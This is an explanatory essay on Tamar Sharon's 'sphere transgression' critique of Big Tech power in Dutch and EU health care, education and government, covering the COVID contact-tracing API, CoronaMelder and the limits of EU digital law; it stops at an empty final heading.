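# Tamar Sharon's public arguments on Big Tech power in the Netherlands and the EU

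## Who Tamar Sharon is and the idea behind her public arguments

Tamar Sharon is a philosopher at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. She studies how health care, education and government change when the largest technology companies start to supply them. These companies, known as Big Tech, are chiefly Alphabet (Google's parent), Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Her central claim is that they can gain illegitimate power over public services even when they handle personal data properly. She has made this argument to Dutch and European policymakers and to the public. It draws on the theory of justice in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), by the American political philosopher Michael Walzer.

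Sharon earned her doctorate at Bar-Ilan University in Israel in 2011 and worked at Maastricht University until 2018, according to Young Academy of Europe's *Tamar Sharon*. Her group at Maastricht specialized in science and technology studies, the study of how people in laboratories, clinics and companies make and use technology. In 2019 she and the computer scientist Bart Jacobs founded iHub, Radboud's interdisciplinary center for research on digitalization and society. The center's work on public values later won a prize of 1.2 million euros, according to Radboud University's *Ammodo Science Award for Tamar Sharon and iHub*, and she leads the team that received it.

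In January 2022, the European Commission appointed her one of fifteen new members of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), an independent body that advises the Commission's president (Radboud University, *Tamar Sharon appointed to European Group on Ethics*). She had already addressed a Dutch audience in the Els Borst Lecture, *Health disrupted* (2020). The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences made her a member in May 2024. iHub (2024) credited her with drawing worldwide attention to the "Googlization of health", her name for the growing role of technology companies in medical research and health care.

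She is still Professor of Philosophy, Digitalization and Society and co-director of iHub. Her staff page, Radboud University's *prof. dr. T. Sharon (Tamar)*, also lists her EGE and academy memberships as current. It does not list her as chair of the Department of Ethics and Political Philosophy, a post she held in 2022 and still held in 2024. It also omits the large Vici grant that the Dutch Research Council gave her in February 2026, so it may be slightly out of date.

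### Walzer's spheres

Walzer argued that a society should distribute different goods by different standards. Medical care, public office, honors, education and money mean different things to the people who make and value them, and the meaning of each good points to the standard for distributing it. Medical care exists to treat the sick, so need should decide who gets it. Office should go to the qualified and honors to those who have earned them. Money and commodities change hands by free exchange, and in a democracy power goes to whoever persuades the most citizens. He called each good or cluster of goods, together with its standard, a sphere.

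Walzer accepts inequality within a sphere. A patient with cancer gets more care than a healthy neighbor, and a good shopkeeper makes more money than a bad one. He objects when an advantage in one sphere brings advantages in another. In a passage that *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice* (Knoll, 2019) treats as central, he imagines two citizens competing for political office. The winner then stands above the loser in politics, which Walzer accepts provided the office does not also bring the winner better medical care, better schools for the children or business openings. His general rule is that nobody should get a good merely because they hold a different one, without regard to what the good they are getting is for.

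Walzer calls a good dominant if, contrary to this rule, the people who hold it can command a wide range of other goods just because they hold it. Noble birth, land and state power have all been dominant at one time or another, and in contemporary societies the dominant good is mainly money. Dominance matters to him because "the dominance of goods makes for the domination of people", a condition he calls tyranny. He applies the word both to a single official who uses political power to get goods from another sphere and to a whole society in which one good commands the rest and the same people come out on top in every sphere. He calls the opposite condition complex equality, in which there are many inequalities but different people come out on top in different spheres. He considers the spheres only relatively autonomous, since what happens in one affects the others.

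### The sphere that Sharon adds

In *Blind-sided by privacy*, Sharon (2020) added a sphere of digital goods to Walzer's theory while discussing the software that Apple and Google built for contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic. She argued that the companies' skill in collecting and analyzing data gives them a legitimate advantage in this sphere. In her view, they do wrong when they convert that advantage into power over health, where epidemiologists should have authority, or over politics, where elected governments should. She calls such a conversion a sphere transgression.

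Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2024), in *Sphere transgressions*, turned the idea into a general framework. The article opens a special issue of the journal *Information, Communication & Society*. Sharon conceived the idea; Steven Kraaijeveld worked through Walzer's book in detail, and Marthe Stevens helped to expand the theory and organized the workshops behind the issue. They credit earlier philosophers, Jeroen van den Hoven and Helen Nissenbaum, with bringing Walzer to digital technology, but those two mostly followed data as it moved from one setting to another. Stevens and her co-authors follow the companies. Their argument, laid out step by step, runs like this:

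1. Society has distinct spheres, each with its own goods and its own standard for distributing them.
2. An advantage that someone gains by a sphere's own standard is fair within that sphere.
3. A fair advantage in one sphere gives no rightful claim to advantage or authority in another.
4. Digital products and expertise form a sphere in which merit is the standard, and Big Tech leads that sphere largely on merit.
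5. Hospitals, schools and governments now want digital expertise so much that the companies which hold it also gain a say in how medicine, teaching and public policy work.
6. Conclusion: that say is illegitimate, whether or not the companies respect privacy.

The claim about merit looks generous, and Stevens and colleagues partly qualify it in a note. They mention manipulative dealings with customers, loss-making services that companies subsidized to win the market, and purchases of smaller rivals to kill off competition. They claim only that many people see Big Tech's success as earned, and the argument needs no more than that. If a company cheated to gain its lead in the digital sphere, converting that lead into power over hospitals would be a second wrong. Granting that the lead is fair separates the complaint about conversion from the familiar one about monopoly.

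The argument depends more on step 5, a factual claim that has to hold in each case. Step 5 also changes Walzer's subject somewhat. He asked mainly which citizens should get which goods, but a technology company gains influence over how a hospital works rather than a share of its care. Stevens and colleagues say little about this difference, but it affects how well some of the standard criticisms of Walzer apply to Sharon.

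### Two hospitals

Two invented cases help test the definition. In the first, a hospital pays a firm to store its patient files. The firm keeps them safe and, when the contract ends, hands them over in a format that any competitor can read. This is not a transgression, because storage is the sort of thing money is supposed to buy, and the hospital's own staff decide what to do with the files.

Another hospital signs the same contract with a different firm, which over several years adds good tools for analyzing the records. A heart disease study, for which the firm has built a module, takes a week to set up, while a study of a rare skin disorder requires exporting records by hand, paying a fee, and waiting three months. The firm forbids nothing, but the research committee gradually favors projects that run on the system, and younger researchers learn not to propose others. The firm's design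 choices now largely determine which diseases the hospital studies, a choice that should depend on medical judgment and patients' needs. This is a sphere transgression even if the firm never looks at the records.

In *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres*, Sharon (2021) raises the same worry about real companies. Once people in medicine see their problems as data management problems, she argues, a data company's technical expertise begins to pass for medical expertise. The company can then start its own research projects, possibly at the expense of diseases it finds less valuable. Her example is Alphabet's involvement in Parkinson's research, which coincided with Google co-founder Sergey Brin's discovery of his own hereditary risk.

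The line is hard to draw because the second hospital never crossed it on any particular day. Each tool was a sensible purchase, and the hospital probably asked for most of them. Stevens and colleagues write that it "takes two to tango" and that the demand from professionals and policymakers deserves as much scrutiny as the supply. They also hold that no technology is an inert instrument, and they cite research showing that digital patient records changed doctors' work regardless of any commercial use of the data. If that is right, the first firm also shapes its hospital a little, which makes the line even less clear.

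A supplier oversteps to the extent that its choices decide questions that belong to medicine, and someone has to judge how far they do. A hospital's dependence on a supplier is not enough to show this either. No hospital can run without electricity, but the power company has no say in its research.

### Objections to the premises

Critics disputed the borders of Walzer's spheres as soon as his book came out. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, reviewing it in The New York Review of Books in April 1983, pointed out that Americans pay for some medical care through taxes, leave much of the rest to the market, and argue constantly about the limits. If they shared an understanding of what medical care is for that settled who should get it, they would have little to argue about. Walzer answered there that July. He wrote that one finds the spheres by studying a particular society and interpreting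 its practices, not by fixing them in advance, and that people can quarrel over a border while sharing a rough idea of the good on either side. Dworkin replied by asking what could make one interpretation better than another without appeal to a more general idea of justice. In *The Limits of Complex Equality* (1984), the legal scholar Linda Mullenix similarly argued that Walzer offers no clear method for resolving conflicts.

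A digital sphere seems even more open to this objection than a medical one, since digital technology is everywhere. Stevens and colleagues ask whether it would be more accurate to speak of a digital layer that runs through all the spheres. They admit that they cannot fully settle the question and appeal to the "heuristic value" of the sphere idea, meaning that it helps people notice risks they would otherwise miss. Sharon made a similar argument in a 2022 talk. According to the University of Amsterdam's summary, she described spheres as a somewhat heuristic concept and a transgression as a "red flag" that calls for deeper investigation.

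This answer is candid, but a red flag shows only where to look for a problem, whereas the 2024 article calls the converted power illegitimate. To support that claim, Stevens and colleagues need reasons from inside the sphere that the company has entered. One is that the companies do not necessarily have the medical, legal or teaching expertise that should guide decisions there. The other is that they do not answer to the public as public bodies do. Both reasons hold even without the idea of a digital sphere. They also depend less on agreed borders between spheres than Walzer's own claims did. Two people can disagree about how much medical care the state should pay for and still agree that skill in cloud storage does not qualify a company to set a hospital's research program.

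Another complaint is that health care and education were never free of markets. Dutch residents buy their health insurance from competing private insurers, and schools have always bought textbooks from publishers. Sharon would grant most of this. Her 2021 article criticizes what the sociologist Viviana Zelizer called the "hostile worlds" doctrine, the belief that the market and the rest of life are and should remain separate. Sharon found that companies, doctors and scientists defend the technology industry's role in medicine by appealing to values such as patient empowerment, efficiency and innovation. Following the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot, she treats these appeals as competing ideas of the common good rather than as cover for profit, and argues that any of them can do damage if it comes to dominate. She fears technical efficiency most, and warns of "a new industrial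 tyranny" in which data expertise confers power everywhere.

Stevens and colleagues similarly reply that digitalization brings a logic of efficiency, standardization and control into a sphere, independently of what markets do there. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the markets already in a sphere excuse new companies entering it. It is less convincing as an account of what is foreign to medicine, because hospitals cared about efficiency and standard procedures long before Google became interested in medicine. The article does not explain how much efficiency or standardization is too much.

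Sharon acknowledged from the start that outsiders often help. She wrote in 2020 that digital contact tracing needs epidemiologists and engineers, and that complete autonomy for each sphere may be neither feasible nor desirable. She asked for conditions on entry, to be set in law, professional practice and oversight. Her team also acknowledges in iHub's *Sphere Transgression Watch*, its online record of such moves, that transgressions "may be beneficial".

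The 2024 article acknowledges this point by discussing other contributions to the special issue. The legal scholar Pietro Ortolani describes movement in the opposite direction, with lawyers bringing legal expertise and values into technology companies, for instance through Facebook's Oversight Board. He calls this counter-transgression and asks whether crossings between spheres might sometimes do good. Stevens interviewed medical researchers in the Netherlands and the United States who use ResearchKit, Apple's software for running studies on iPhones. She found that they neither simply welcomed nor resisted it, but used various tactics to make it serve their own needs.

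These concessions make the position more sensible but the term "transgression" more awkward. If a transgression is by definition an illegitimate conversion of power, a beneficial transgression is a wrong that happens to have good results. If the word only means crossing from one sphere into another, using it is not a criticism, and a further test is needed to separate good crossings from bad ones. The closest thing to that test in the 2024 article is its pair of reasons about expertise and accountability. For example, an engineer who works under a hospital's doctors adds to what they can do and leaves the decisions to them.

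Sharon is still working on the theory. iHub's *Prof. Tamar Sharon Awarded Prestigious NWO VICI Grant* (2026) describes her Vici project, DigiPub, which will study health, education and public administration and use the results to develop a "sphere-centric theory of justice." The project distinguishes between a sector's autonomy and its integrity. A sector loses autonomy when it comes to depend on Big Tech and is no longer under democratic oversight. It loses integrity when convenience, efficiency and personalization push aside its own values, such as empathy and continuity of care in medicine or personal development in education. A sector could keep its autonomy but lose integrity if, for example, a ministry built its own patient-record system without an American supplier but the system left nurses with less time for patients.

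## Why protecting privacy is not enough: her arguments about health care

Sharon was writing about technology companies in medicine several years before she applied Walzer's theory to them. In *Apple and Google Plan to Reinvent Health Care. Should We Worry?*, an essay published by The Hastings Center in January 2016, she sorted the ethical problems into three groups: research ethics, privacy, and control over future research. She called privacy one of the most pressing concerns and warned that nobody could guarantee anonymity any longer. She discussed control over research last, and part of her evidence was that Duke University had announced its work on a Google health study with the line "Duke and Stanford to Assist Google X", rather than saying that Google would assist the universities.

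By 2020 she had reversed the order. The pandemic was a case in which most experts said the companies had protected privacy properly.

### The contact-tracing software

Contact tracers find people who have been near an infected person and tell them what to do next. In the spring of 2020 they could not keep up, and many governments wanted to use phones for part of the work. A phone can broadcast a random number over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and keep a log of the numbers it receives from phones nearby. The dispute was about what should happen to the logs. In a centralized system, phones send their logs to a database run by a health authority, which works out whom to warn. In a decentralized system, the log stays on the phone, and each phone checks whether it has been near an infected user's phone.

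In April 2020 Apple and Google announced an application programming interface (API), a set of functions in iPhones and Android phones that health authorities' contact-tracing apps could use. It was decentralized, so no authority held a list of who had met whom. The random numbers that phones exchanged changed every 10 to 20 minutes, the system did not need location data, and an infected person's phone released its numbers only if that person agreed.

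Apple and Google's plan was almost exactly what privacy experts had asked for. A group of European academics had already published a decentralized design called DP-3T, and one of them, Marcel Salathé, said that the companies had included most of what the group proposed. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy watchdog, backed the plan at once. Sharon explained in her July 2020 paper on the case that campaigners feared governments would acquire surveillance powers in an emergency and then keep them, as they had after September 11, 2001. A few experts dissented. Privacy researcher Jaap-Henk Hoepman warned that building contact tracing into the operating system would leave a dormant tool for mass surveillance on every phone, under the two companies' control.

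The companies also restricted the API to decentralized apps, and Apple did not let apps keep using Bluetooth in the background without it. Health ministries had little alternative, since the two companies' operating systems had 99.75 percent of the world market, according to a study of the British app by the London think tank Chatham House. Apple and Google argued that if they let governments collect even an anonymized overview of people's contacts, other governments could use the precedent to track their populations.

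This limited what health authorities could do with the data. Some phones pick up Bluetooth signals from as far as 30 meters away, and the signals pass through walls, so many of the "contacts" a phone records carry no risk of infection. Some public health officials wanted the data in one place so that staff could remove such contacts before anyone received a warning. Staff could also have seen where infections were clustering. The public health professionals Chatham House interviewed all considered centralized data essential for epidemiology.

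### CoronaMelder

On April 7, 2020, the Dutch health minister, Hugo de Jonge, announced plans for an app because the municipal health services had too few contact tracers. In *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, Siffels and Sharon (2024) traced the official documents from that announcement to December and found that the problem the app was supposed to solve kept changing, while the plan to build it did not.

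The API had a good deal to do with this. Tracers need personal data, which the API did not pass on, so an app that ran on it could not relieve them of work. Nor could it show how the virus was spreading. What it could do was send warnings quickly, including to strangers such as the diners at the next table, and the ministry came to describe slow and incomplete manual tracing as the problem. (Officials had started to talk this way at a public testing weekend in April, before they had chosen the API, so the companies were not the only cause.)

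De Jonge at first wanted 60 percent of the population to use the app, but by September he declined to name a number. In November, when 22.5 percent had downloaded it, the ministry judged it by how quickly it warned people. Of those who requested a test and reported a warning from the app, 99.8 percent had not yet heard from a tracer. That figure does not measure how many infections the app caught. CoronaMelder cost 23 million euros. A second app, which did help the tracers, came out nine months after it with little publicity.

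Others in the Netherlands also worried about the companies' position. In *Corona-app vraagt om meer toezicht op grote techbedrijven* ("Corona app calls for more oversight of big tech companies"), an article in the newspaper de Volkskrant, Helberger and Eskens (2020) argued that the temporary law on the app contained too few safeguards against the power of Google and Apple. A columnist in the Dutch IT magazine Computable complained that outsiders could not fully inspect the companies' part of the system.

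### Does privacy-friendly software shift power?

Sharon (2020) discussed the case in *When Google and Apple get privacy right, is there still something wrong?* on April 15, within days of the companies' announcement. She doubted that the apps would work and noted that people over 80, who were most at risk, were the least likely to own a smartphone. She made her full argument in a July paper. A privacy review covers who can see the data but not who chose the design, and two companies had chosen it for most of the governments that wanted an app. She concluded that the companies had gone beyond lending their expertise and had decided which apps could exist and how governments could use them.

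She also argued that epidemiologists lost influence to engineers. Unlike a phone alert, a human tracer judges which meetings mattered, gains people's trust, and finds out whether someone in quarantine has food in the house or children to look after.

Her evidence about power came largely from officials who had lost an argument with Apple and Google. French officials, who wanted a centralized app, said that the companies would not discuss alternatives. A representative of the Latvian government, which did adopt the API, wrote of running "into a Silicon Valley-built brick wall." These officials had an interest in blaming the companies, but events in the UK support their account. The UK spent about £11.8 million on a centralized app that had trouble detecting locked iPhones. Apple refused to change its rule, and in June 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, called the company "intransigent".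 The government abandoned the app and switched to the API.

A clearer test came in April 2021, when Apple and Google blocked an update to the National Health Service (NHS) app used in England and Wales, as Meyer (2021) reported in *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles*. People could already use the app to scan a code when they entered a pub or restaurant, and it warned them if the local authorities later flagged the place as a hotspot. The update would have encouraged infected users to upload the list of places they had visited, so that warnings could go out without waiting for the authorities. ITPro's *Apple and Google block NHS COVID-19 app update* explained that the companies' rules forbade apps to share a phone's location data with a health authority. An elected government wanted the upload function and users could have declined it, so it is hard to describe the companies' decision to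 block it as mere technical support.

The veto had limits, though. Scotland's check-in app, which had been running since December 2020, was separate from its contact-tracing app, so the companies' rules for contact-tracing apps did not apply to it. England could have done the same, but it would have had to ask people to install a second app.

A more serious objection is that the companies may have been right. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organization, told Meyer that people should be concerned about the companies' power, but also about the government's desire for surveillance powers and personal data. He had some grounds for concern about the government, since leaked advice had suggested that ministers could be given the means to identify users of the first British app, and the government had launched that app without the impact assessment that data protection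 law required. Chatham House nonetheless thought the app's design respected privacy in most other ways.

Sharon can grant that the block did some good, because her complaint is about who decided. A court, a regulator or Parliament could also have stopped the update, and would have been accountable for the decision. This reply is strong for Britain and the Netherlands but weaker for countries without independent courts, where a refusal by Apple may be the only restraint on the state. Apple could hardly make exceptions for governments it trusts, since choosing them would be more political than refusing every government. This problem is probably the best argument for what the companies did, and the 2020 paper does not address it.

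The evidence also does not show that their rules made the pandemic worse. Norway and Lithuania abandoned centralized apps over privacy. The British government bypassed local public health teams after a decade of cuts to them, and no app could have made up for that. Sending the data to a central server would not have made Bluetooth any better at telling risky contacts from harmless ones. Sharon's case supports a claim about power but does not settle whether patients were worse off.

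Sharon has since qualified her argument. Siffels and Sharon write that governments became dependent on the companies only because they had already decided that they needed an app. Apple had no veto over human contact tracers. This shifts much of the responsibility from the companies to the ministries, and it suggests a simpler remedy than regulating phone makers, which is to ask whether an app is needed before asking how to design one.

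### The Els Borst Lecture

In November 2020 Sharon gave the eighth Els Borst Lecture for the Centre for Ethics and Health, which informs the Dutch government and public about ethical questions in medicine. The lecture is broader in scope than the paper. Sharon called health a "super-value" because hardly anyone argues against it, so other values can give way to it without much debate. She discussed three values that she thought were at risk.

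**Autonomy.** Medicine now uses data from well outside the clinic. Project Baseline, a study by Alphabet's life sciences company Verily with Stanford and Duke, set out to collect blood and genetic data from some 10,000 healthy volunteers, along with their phone calls, tweets and insurance claims. Other researchers study mental health through public Twitter posts, which is legal, but Sharon doubted that people who tweet about their depression have meaningfully consented to medical research. She allowed that such research may serve the public good. She worried more that people who are constantly watched and coached, including by themselves, lose the "breathing room" in which they form their own views of how to live. A third of the lecture still defends privacy, as something people need in order to be autonomous.

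Sharon's main example of unfairness was an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as home visits. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated high cost as a sign of serious illness. But the American health system had historically spent less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave black patients lower risk scores. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who discovered this, then worked with the manufacturer on a version that also predicted health, and the bias fell by 84 percent. Sharon also described Jvion, a company that used 4,000 facts about a person, including car ownership and loan repayments, to predict who would benefit from treatment.

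She acknowledged that these cases came from the United States and that Dutch law guarantees access to care. She thought the Netherlands should be vigilant anyway, since it also wants to cut costs and predict which patients a treatment will help. That is reasonable, but neither case involves Big Tech. A small supplier or a hospital's own programmers could make the same mistake about cost, so keeping Google out of hospitals would not prevent it.

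**The common good.** Here she came to the Googlization of health. Her two largest numbers were these:

- DeepMind, Google's AI company, had access to the medical data of some 1.6 million patients through a partnership with three NHS hospitals, without the patients' explicit consent.
- Google had access to data on 50 million people through Ascension, a company that runs hundreds of American hospitals, again without explicit consent.

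Both are privacy complaints, so they do little to show that privacy is "only the tip of the iceberg", as she put it. Reporting on Ascension supplies a different complaint, but it concerns the hospital chain's motive, not Google's. According to documents described in Open Markets Institute's *Google Could Revolutionize Health Care IT*, Ascension hoped to mine its patients' data for ways to earn more revenue from them.

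Her better evidence concerned companies that control what researchers need. The genetic testing company 23andMe, which Google had backed, owned one of the largest databases of human DNA and charged researchers for access. At Radboud's own medical center, Verily was working on a study in which people with early Parkinson's disease wore a Verily device that collected data all day. Sharon asked who would run such partnerships and who would choose the research questions. Her example of Sergey Brin, which she used here too, shows how a rich man's interest can steer money. But Parkinson's is a serious disease, and medical charities often begin with a founder's illness. To show harm, she would need a case in which other research lost staff or funding as a result, and the lecture does not contain one.

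The British data regulator ruled in 2017 that the NHS trust had broken data protection law by giving DeepMind the records. Google announced in 2021 that it would shut down Streams, the app that came out of the partnership, so the app never became indispensable to British hospitals. The English courts later rejected a claim on behalf of the patients. By contrast, Wayne Health's *The Future of Health Care* cites a 2021 report that Ascension was expanding its pilot of a Google tool for health records. 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, and a nonprofit led by its co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought the company, including its database, for $305 million. The sale fits Sharon's worry about gatekeepers, because customers had no vote on who the next gatekeeper would be.

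Sharon still saw a place for technology in medicine. She said continuous data could help doctors prevent illness instead of only treating it, and that AI had been successful at detecting eye disease and breast cancer. She also spoke well of Apple's ResearchKit, which then supported more than 20 studies with over 100,000 participants and let researchers recruit far more people than usual and follow them in real time. But she argued that a society in which a few companies dominate every sphere is a tyranny even if its members are healthier.

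Her proposals were fairly general. She suggested that the law may need to establish rights to be free from surveillance and not to be profiled, coached or nudged, and she credited the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch body that studies technology and society, with work towards this. She wanted governance rules for partnerships between companies and public research institutions, with checks and balances on responsibility and control. She also wanted doctors, computer scientists, lawyers, ethicists and social scientists to work together, for instance on what fairness should mean in a medical algorithm, and policymakers to act on the results.

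The right not to be nudged would need the most work to define. Doctors routinely nudge patients to stop smoking or take their pills, and a reminder from a hospital's app does much the same thing. Sharon presumably objects to neither, but she did not say which nudges the right would rule out.

### Later commentary

Sharon stated the argument most sharply in *Beyond privacy*, a later op-ed for openDemocracy. She wrote that there had been relatively few privacy scandals around Big Tech in medicine, and that the companies' plans often did not depend on exploiting anyone's data. Apple, for example, does not need to see the data researchers collect with ResearchKit. Verily was trying to develop digital biomarkers for Parkinson's, which are signs of the disease that a device can measure. If these prove accurate, future research may come to rely on them, which would make Verily indispensable without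 breaking any data protection rules.

This argument is persuasive about Verily. ResearchKit is a weaker example, because Apple published it as open-source software, and any power the company has over researchers comes mostly from the iPhone. Sharon also went too far in calling privacy a "non-issue" in the Parkinson's study. As she wrote in her own 2016 essay, health data are valuable, people will try to steal them, and removing names does not reliably protect anyone.

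The op-ed objects to the companies' influence on the same two grounds as her article with Stevens and Kraaijeveld, expertise and accountability. The objection about expertise may not last, since companies can hire experts. Her 2020 paper cites a report that Apple had hired nearly 50 doctors by 2018. Companies can't acquire accountability as easily, so it is a safer basis for her case in health care. Her research project has added a financial objection that was not in the lecture. Radboud University's summary of the findings lists the risk that companies exploit public data without fair compensation.

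Riemens's *Thinking beyond privacy*, a write-up of a talk and interview that Sharon gave at a PublicSpaces conference, puts the contact-tracing case under the heading "Privacy as smokescreen", which suggests that Apple and Google used privacy to hide what they were doing. Sharon's argument does not depend on this, and in the op-ed she set the companies' motives aside. She claimed there that an approach centered on privacy may be "counterproductive", because privacy-friendly products help the companies enter new sectors. This is true only if some hospitals or governments accepted a company they would otherwise have turned away. France comes closest to an example. It rejected the API, and the press portrayed it as caring less about privacy than Apple and Google did, but it still went ahead with its own app.

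## What European digital law leaves out, and what she wants added

If data protection law does not stop a technology company from gaining power over a hospital, another European law might. Sharon looked into this with Raphaël Gellert, a legal scholar at Radboud who works on data protection. Sharon and Gellert (2023), in *Regulating Big Tech expansionism?*, argued that the EU's digital laws do not properly address three risks that go beyond privacy:

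- The public sector gets a poor return on what it contributes. A hospital's specialists might spend years helping a company improve a product, for example, and the hospital then pays full price for it.
- A sector changes to suit the interests of technology companies.
- The public comes to depend on these companies for basic goods such as care and schooling.

Stevens and colleagues write that Marjolein Lanzing, a member of Sharon's team, warned of similar risks when the American data-analysis company Palantir moved into health care.

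Four laws matter most to the argument:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the conditions for using data about identifiable people and gives those people rights over it.
- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes rules on "gatekeepers", the companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach customers. They must, for instance, give rival apps a fair chance.
- The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to act on illegal content. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider dangers to society, known as systemic risks.
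- The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and requires companies to test and document "high-risk" systems. It was still a proposal when Sharon and Gellert wrote.

Sharon presented the article in November 2023 at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR). IViR's lecture announcement, *Regulating Big Tech expansionism?* (2023), suggests that the failure may be inherent in Europe's strategy, because the laws protect data, civil and political rights, and fair markets, but the companies' expansion often threatens something else.

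### Three mismatches

The GDPR applies only when someone handles personal data, but companies can gain influence over a public service without handling its data, as Apple and Google did with their contact-tracing software. A stricter GDPR would do nothing about such cases. This is hard to dispute, though it is more a criticism of relying on the GDPR than of the GDPR itself, which was not written to manage a hospital's suppliers. Sharon and Gellert say only that data is "not always" at stake, and it was at stake in several of the health care cases that Sharon uses elsewhere. *Law, neuroscience, and authenticity by design* makes a similar criticism of the GDPR's limits in web design, where designers can steer people's choices in ways that the regulation does not specifically forbid.

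The mismatch over rights is less clear-cut. Sharon and Gellert argue that EU digital law concentrates on civil and political rights, such as free speech, privacy and a fair trial, when social and economic rights, such as those to schooling and medical care, may be in more danger. *Mapping the regulatory landscape for artificial intelligence in health* notes that an international covenant on social and economic rights recognizes health as one of them. Suppose a hospital's software keeps every record private and treats all groups of patients alike, but the supplier triples its price and the hospital closes a ward to pay for it. Some patients would lose care even though nobody had lost a civil right.

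The AI Act complicates this claim. Its high-risk list includes software that helps decide who gets into a school or qualifies for public benefits, so lawmakers did have social rights in mind. But while the Act protects the applicant against a bad decision, it does not protect the school's ability to teach without a particular supplier. *Europe's digital dilemma* (2025), a University of Amsterdam interview with the political scientist Daniel Mügge, opens with the question of whether the Act focuses too much on the individual and neglects broader social issues. Sharon and Gellert's complaint is probably better put that way too, as a complaint that the law overlooks institutions, whichever kind of right is involved.

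The DMA aims to create a level playing field for businesses, according to *The Brussels Effect, European Regulatory Power and Political Capital*. Sharon and Gellert reply that health and education are parts of society that need protection from the logic of markets and of digital technology, not markets that need fairer competition. Google, for example, awards "Reference School" certificates to schools that make outstanding use of its products, and it trains teachers to use them. A rival offering its own certificates would give schools more choice of supplier without reducing suppliers' influence on teaching.

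Laws that focus on markets are poorly suited to stopping companies from reshaping a sector, but they are much better suited to reducing dependence, because a school that can easily switch suppliers can also refuse their demands. Friends of Europe's *The strategic encounter between health innovation and DMA/DSA regulation* presents the two acts as potentially good for health care, since the DMA makes room for new firms and the DSA makes online services more accountable to patients. The DMA might also have helped health ministries in 2020 had it been in force, as it obliges Apple and Google to open many phone functions to other developers.

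Part of the pattern comes from the EU's treaties, which leave member states in charge of organizing health care and schools but let the EU make rules for the single market. The EU passed the DMA, the DSA and most of the AI Act on that basis. This division of powers supports the suggestion that the mismatch is inherent. It also means that national parliaments, including the Dutch one, would have to pass much of what Sharon wants.

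### A free program for a hospital

An invented case shows how the four laws work together. A large technology company gives a hospital a free AI program that reads referral letters and sorts patients by urgency. The program runs on the hospital's own computers, so the company never sees the letters. The company offers every hospital the same terms and breaks no competition rule.

The engineers defined urgency as the risk of death within a year, and patients with chronic pain now wait longer. Nurses suggest hundreds of improvements, which the company builds into a version it sells abroad. After five years, no one at the hospital still knows how to sort referrals by hand, and the company announces a fee.

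| Law | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The hospital needs a lawful basis for using the letters and must keep them secure. | The company handles no personal data, so it has almost no duties. |
| DMA | Nothing, unless the program relies on a service that the Commission has designated, such as the company's phone operating system. | The program is not one of the platform services that the act covers. |
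| DSA | Nothing, because the program is not an online service that carries other people's content. | All three of Sharon and Gellert's risks. |
| AI Act | The company must test and document the program and make human oversight possible, even though it charges nothing at first. | An accurate, well-documented program can still change who gets care first and become very hard to replace. |

The AI Act helps most in this case, because its documentation rules would make it easier for a doctor to find out how the program defines urgency and to object. But it leaves the hospital to deal with the fee, the nurses' unpaid contribution and the loss of skills.

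Michael Veale, a British scholar of technology law, criticized the AI Act for treating AI as a product. According to the University of Groningen's *AI Act makes Europe forerunner yet there are plenty of concerns too*, he said this leaves out large platform providers such as Microsoft and Google and mainly targets smaller companies that apply their technology. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a colleague of Sharon's at Radboud, also questioned classifying AI as a product. Veale's point needs some qualification, because the final Act has separate rules for companies, including Google, that make general-purpose AI models. But those rules cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the safety of the most powerful models, and none of them would help a hospital leave its supplier.

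A product law also starts too late to address one of Sharon's concerns. Her research project on Big Tech in health studied "technosolutionism", the belief that complex social problems have simple technological solutions. According to the project's results on CORDIS, the EU's research database, an ethics focused on design is poorly suited to dealing with this belief. An inspector can check whether the referral program works as described, but it isn't the inspector's job to judge whether the hospital needed a program or another pain specialist.

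### Her proposals

Sharon had already raised some of these points with people who work on EU law. In May 2022 she spoke on a panel in Amsterdam at the conference of PublicSpaces, a Dutch coalition of public organizations that wants an internet based on public values. The panel also included Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, Lotje Beek of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, and Claudine Vliegen of the Dutch representation in Brussels. The program, PublicSpaces' *The state of play of European legislation*, listed their subjects as the DMA and DSA, the coming AI Act and Data Act, and what might still be missing once those laws were in place.

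Riemens reported that Sharon applauded the EU's aim of regulating Big Tech but said an overarching framework was missing. She argued that none of the acts treated society as a collection of sectors that provide fundamental public goods. She wanted stricter rules, with conditions on what companies may do in public services: "we need to stay in control over what their role is." She also called for digitalization without marketization, meaning roughly that public services should be able to use digital tools without becoming markets for the companies that make them.

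Riemens suggested that the public projects shown at the conference might serve as inspiration. One was PubHubs, a privacy-friendly social network from the media scholar José van Dijck and Bart Jacobs, with whom Sharon founded iHub. The panel, which included Sharon, also concluded that the EU lacked policies to support public digital spaces and infrastructure, according to *The EU digital strategy* (2022) from Open Future, the think tank that hosted the session.

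"Digitalization without marketization" fits awkwardly with her own theory, in which digitalization can damage a sphere even without the market. On that theory, a publicly owned referral program could rank chronic pain patients last, just as a commercial one does. Removing the market would address the fee and probably the poor return to the public, but doctors would still have to check how the program defined urgency.

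Her proposals are general and leave out most of the legal detail. She did not say which conditions a company must meet, who would check them, or what would happen to a company that failed. In the same interview, she listed two open questions: how to identify a sphere transgression, and whether public sectors can work with these companies without one. Lawmakers would need to answer both before they could draft a rule.

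The three risks suggest what such rules might contain. A law could give public bodies a share of the income from products their staff helped develop. It could leave the final say over medical criteria with doctors, and it could require hospitals to test, before signing a contract, whether they could manage without the supplier. Sharon proposed none of these measures in 2022, but each is specific enough for a health ministry to estimate its cost.

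### The Commission's ethics group

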